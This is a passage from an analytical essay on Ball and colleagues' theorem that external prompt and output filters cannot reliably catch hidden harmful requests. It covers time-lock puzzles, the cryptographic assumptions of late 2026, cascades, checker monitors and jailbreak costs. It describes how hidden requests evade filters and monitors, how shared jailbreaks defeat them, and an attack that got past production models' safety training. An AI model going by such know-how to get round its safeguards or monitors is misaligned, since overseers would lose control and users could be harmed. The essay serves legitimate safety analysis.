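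A filter on the model's answers can catch what a filter on prompts misses, because the reply to a hidden request may be readable instructions for making a weapon. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem about answers covers cases where harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from certain clients.

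The proof makes the harm extremely hard to recognise. It assumes a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and it uses a puzzle that takes exponentially longer to solve than the model takes to run. No human user could solve that puzzle either. To use the answer, an attacker would need a puzzle that takes less time to solve, and a reviewer who spent as long as the attacker could solve it too. But the reviewer would have to spend that long on every answer, because there is no sign of which ones hide something. Slow checks after the fact are therefore possible in principle but might take far too much time.

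Ball and colleagues conclude that carrying out an output in the world is ultimately the only way to judge how harmful it is. This may be true of the answers in their proof, but it is too strong as a general claim, because people can tell that a recipe for nerve gas is dangerous without following it.

The theorem still applies to a cascade whose first stage is a weak filter that reads only the prompt. If that stage escalates 10% of harmless prompts, it would escalate only about 10% of hidden harmful ones, no better than picking prompts at random. The second stage can't catch the rest because it never sees them.

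### The cryptographic assumptions in December 2026

People trust these assumptions because years of attempts to break the systems that depend on them have failed. In 2026, AI made such attempts much more powerful.

The 1996 puzzle is the most vulnerable because anyone who can factor n can take the maker's shortcut. A fast enough factoring method would therefore let a filter open the puzzle, and a large quantum computer could factor n that quickly. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reported in September that an Anthropic researcher had used Claude to factor an 896-bit number of the relevant kind on ordinary computers, but that 2,048-bit numbers were still too large to factor this way.

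On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers, which rely on different mathematics. The obvious guess is that the weaknesses involve factoring, but this is only a guess. Until the details are public, we can't tell whether the 1996 puzzle is still sound.

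The main theorem doesn't depend on that puzzle alone. In the revised version, any time-lock puzzle works as long as one-way functions exist, and cryptographers have built newer puzzles from a version of Learning With Errors, a problem about grids of points called lattices. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack exploits extra algebraic structure that some systems add for efficiency. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems without that structure, which the group considers meaningful evidence that they are secure. The original form of Learning With Errors lacks that structure, so puzzles built on it still look sound.

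The group also mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a standard logic problem takes to solve. The filtering theorems don't assume that hypothesis.

One-way functions are a weaker assumption, and there are many candidates. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. No production system uses the shortened version. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (December 4, 2026) states that the evidence so far did not show the mathematical foundations of digital security crumbling. Goldwasser co-authored the filtering theorems and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

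The main theorem therefore probably still holds, though the puzzle in its original proof is more doubtful than the result. If every time-lock puzzle turned out to be breakable, the proof would fail, but existing filters would not catch any more attacks than they do now.

### Guarantees and raised costs

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from a filter that has no access to the model's internals. In the 2025 version, they express this as the principle that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They therefore argue that government auditors should have access to a model's weights.

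The paper argues against relying on a more powerful filter because, if a trustworthy filter were as capable as the model, people could use the filter and do without the model. It makes the same objection to the "Scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own and could monitor more dangerous agents. But a Scientist AI is designed not to act, so people might still want an agent to do the work while the Scientist AI checks it. A checker can also be useful without being more capable than the model it checks. For example, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode doesn't receive the agent's justifications for its actions, so they can't influence its decisions.

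Putting judgment inside the model might not be enough either. The attack on production models got past their safety training, even though a model has complete access to its own internals.

The revised paper goes further and says that resources invested in safety "must match or exceed those invested in capability". The theorem doesn't support this. It sets a minimum number of sequential steps on each prompt for a filter that can't see inside the model, which doesn't determine how a company should divide its budget. The theorem also doesn't apply to a probe inside the model, which uses almost no computation.

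Engineers can justify a filter without a guarantee that it catches every attack, as long as it makes attacks take longer, fail more often or expose the attacker. Companies measure this benefit by counting the hours that paid testers need to find a jailbreak. Suppose an attack takes an hour to find on average without a filter and 30 hours with one, and that an attacker is equally likely to succeed in any given hour. An attacker who gives up after ten hours would almost certainly succeed without the filter, but would have a 28% chance with it. The theorem doesn't contradict this, because it concerns the best possible attack on a specially built model, and most attackers have neither.

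This defence is weaker when attackers share what they find. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that took 30 hours to develop, the next person can use it in minutes, and the filter barely slows attackers until the operator notices and retrains it. The defence is also weaker when a single success could be catastrophic. A filter that stops 99% of attempts prevents most of the losses from credit card fraud, but it may still let through the one request that helps somebody build a biological weapon.

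Ball and colleagues object only to relying on an external filter by itself, which none of the large companies does. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, also train their models to refuse, and their newer filters read the model's activations. The theorem matters most to a regulator or customer who can't inspect the model and is asked to accept an outside filter as proof that the model is safe. Thousands of hours of failed attacks give them evidence about the attacks people tried, but no amount of such testing can rule out the kind of hidden weakness used in the proof.
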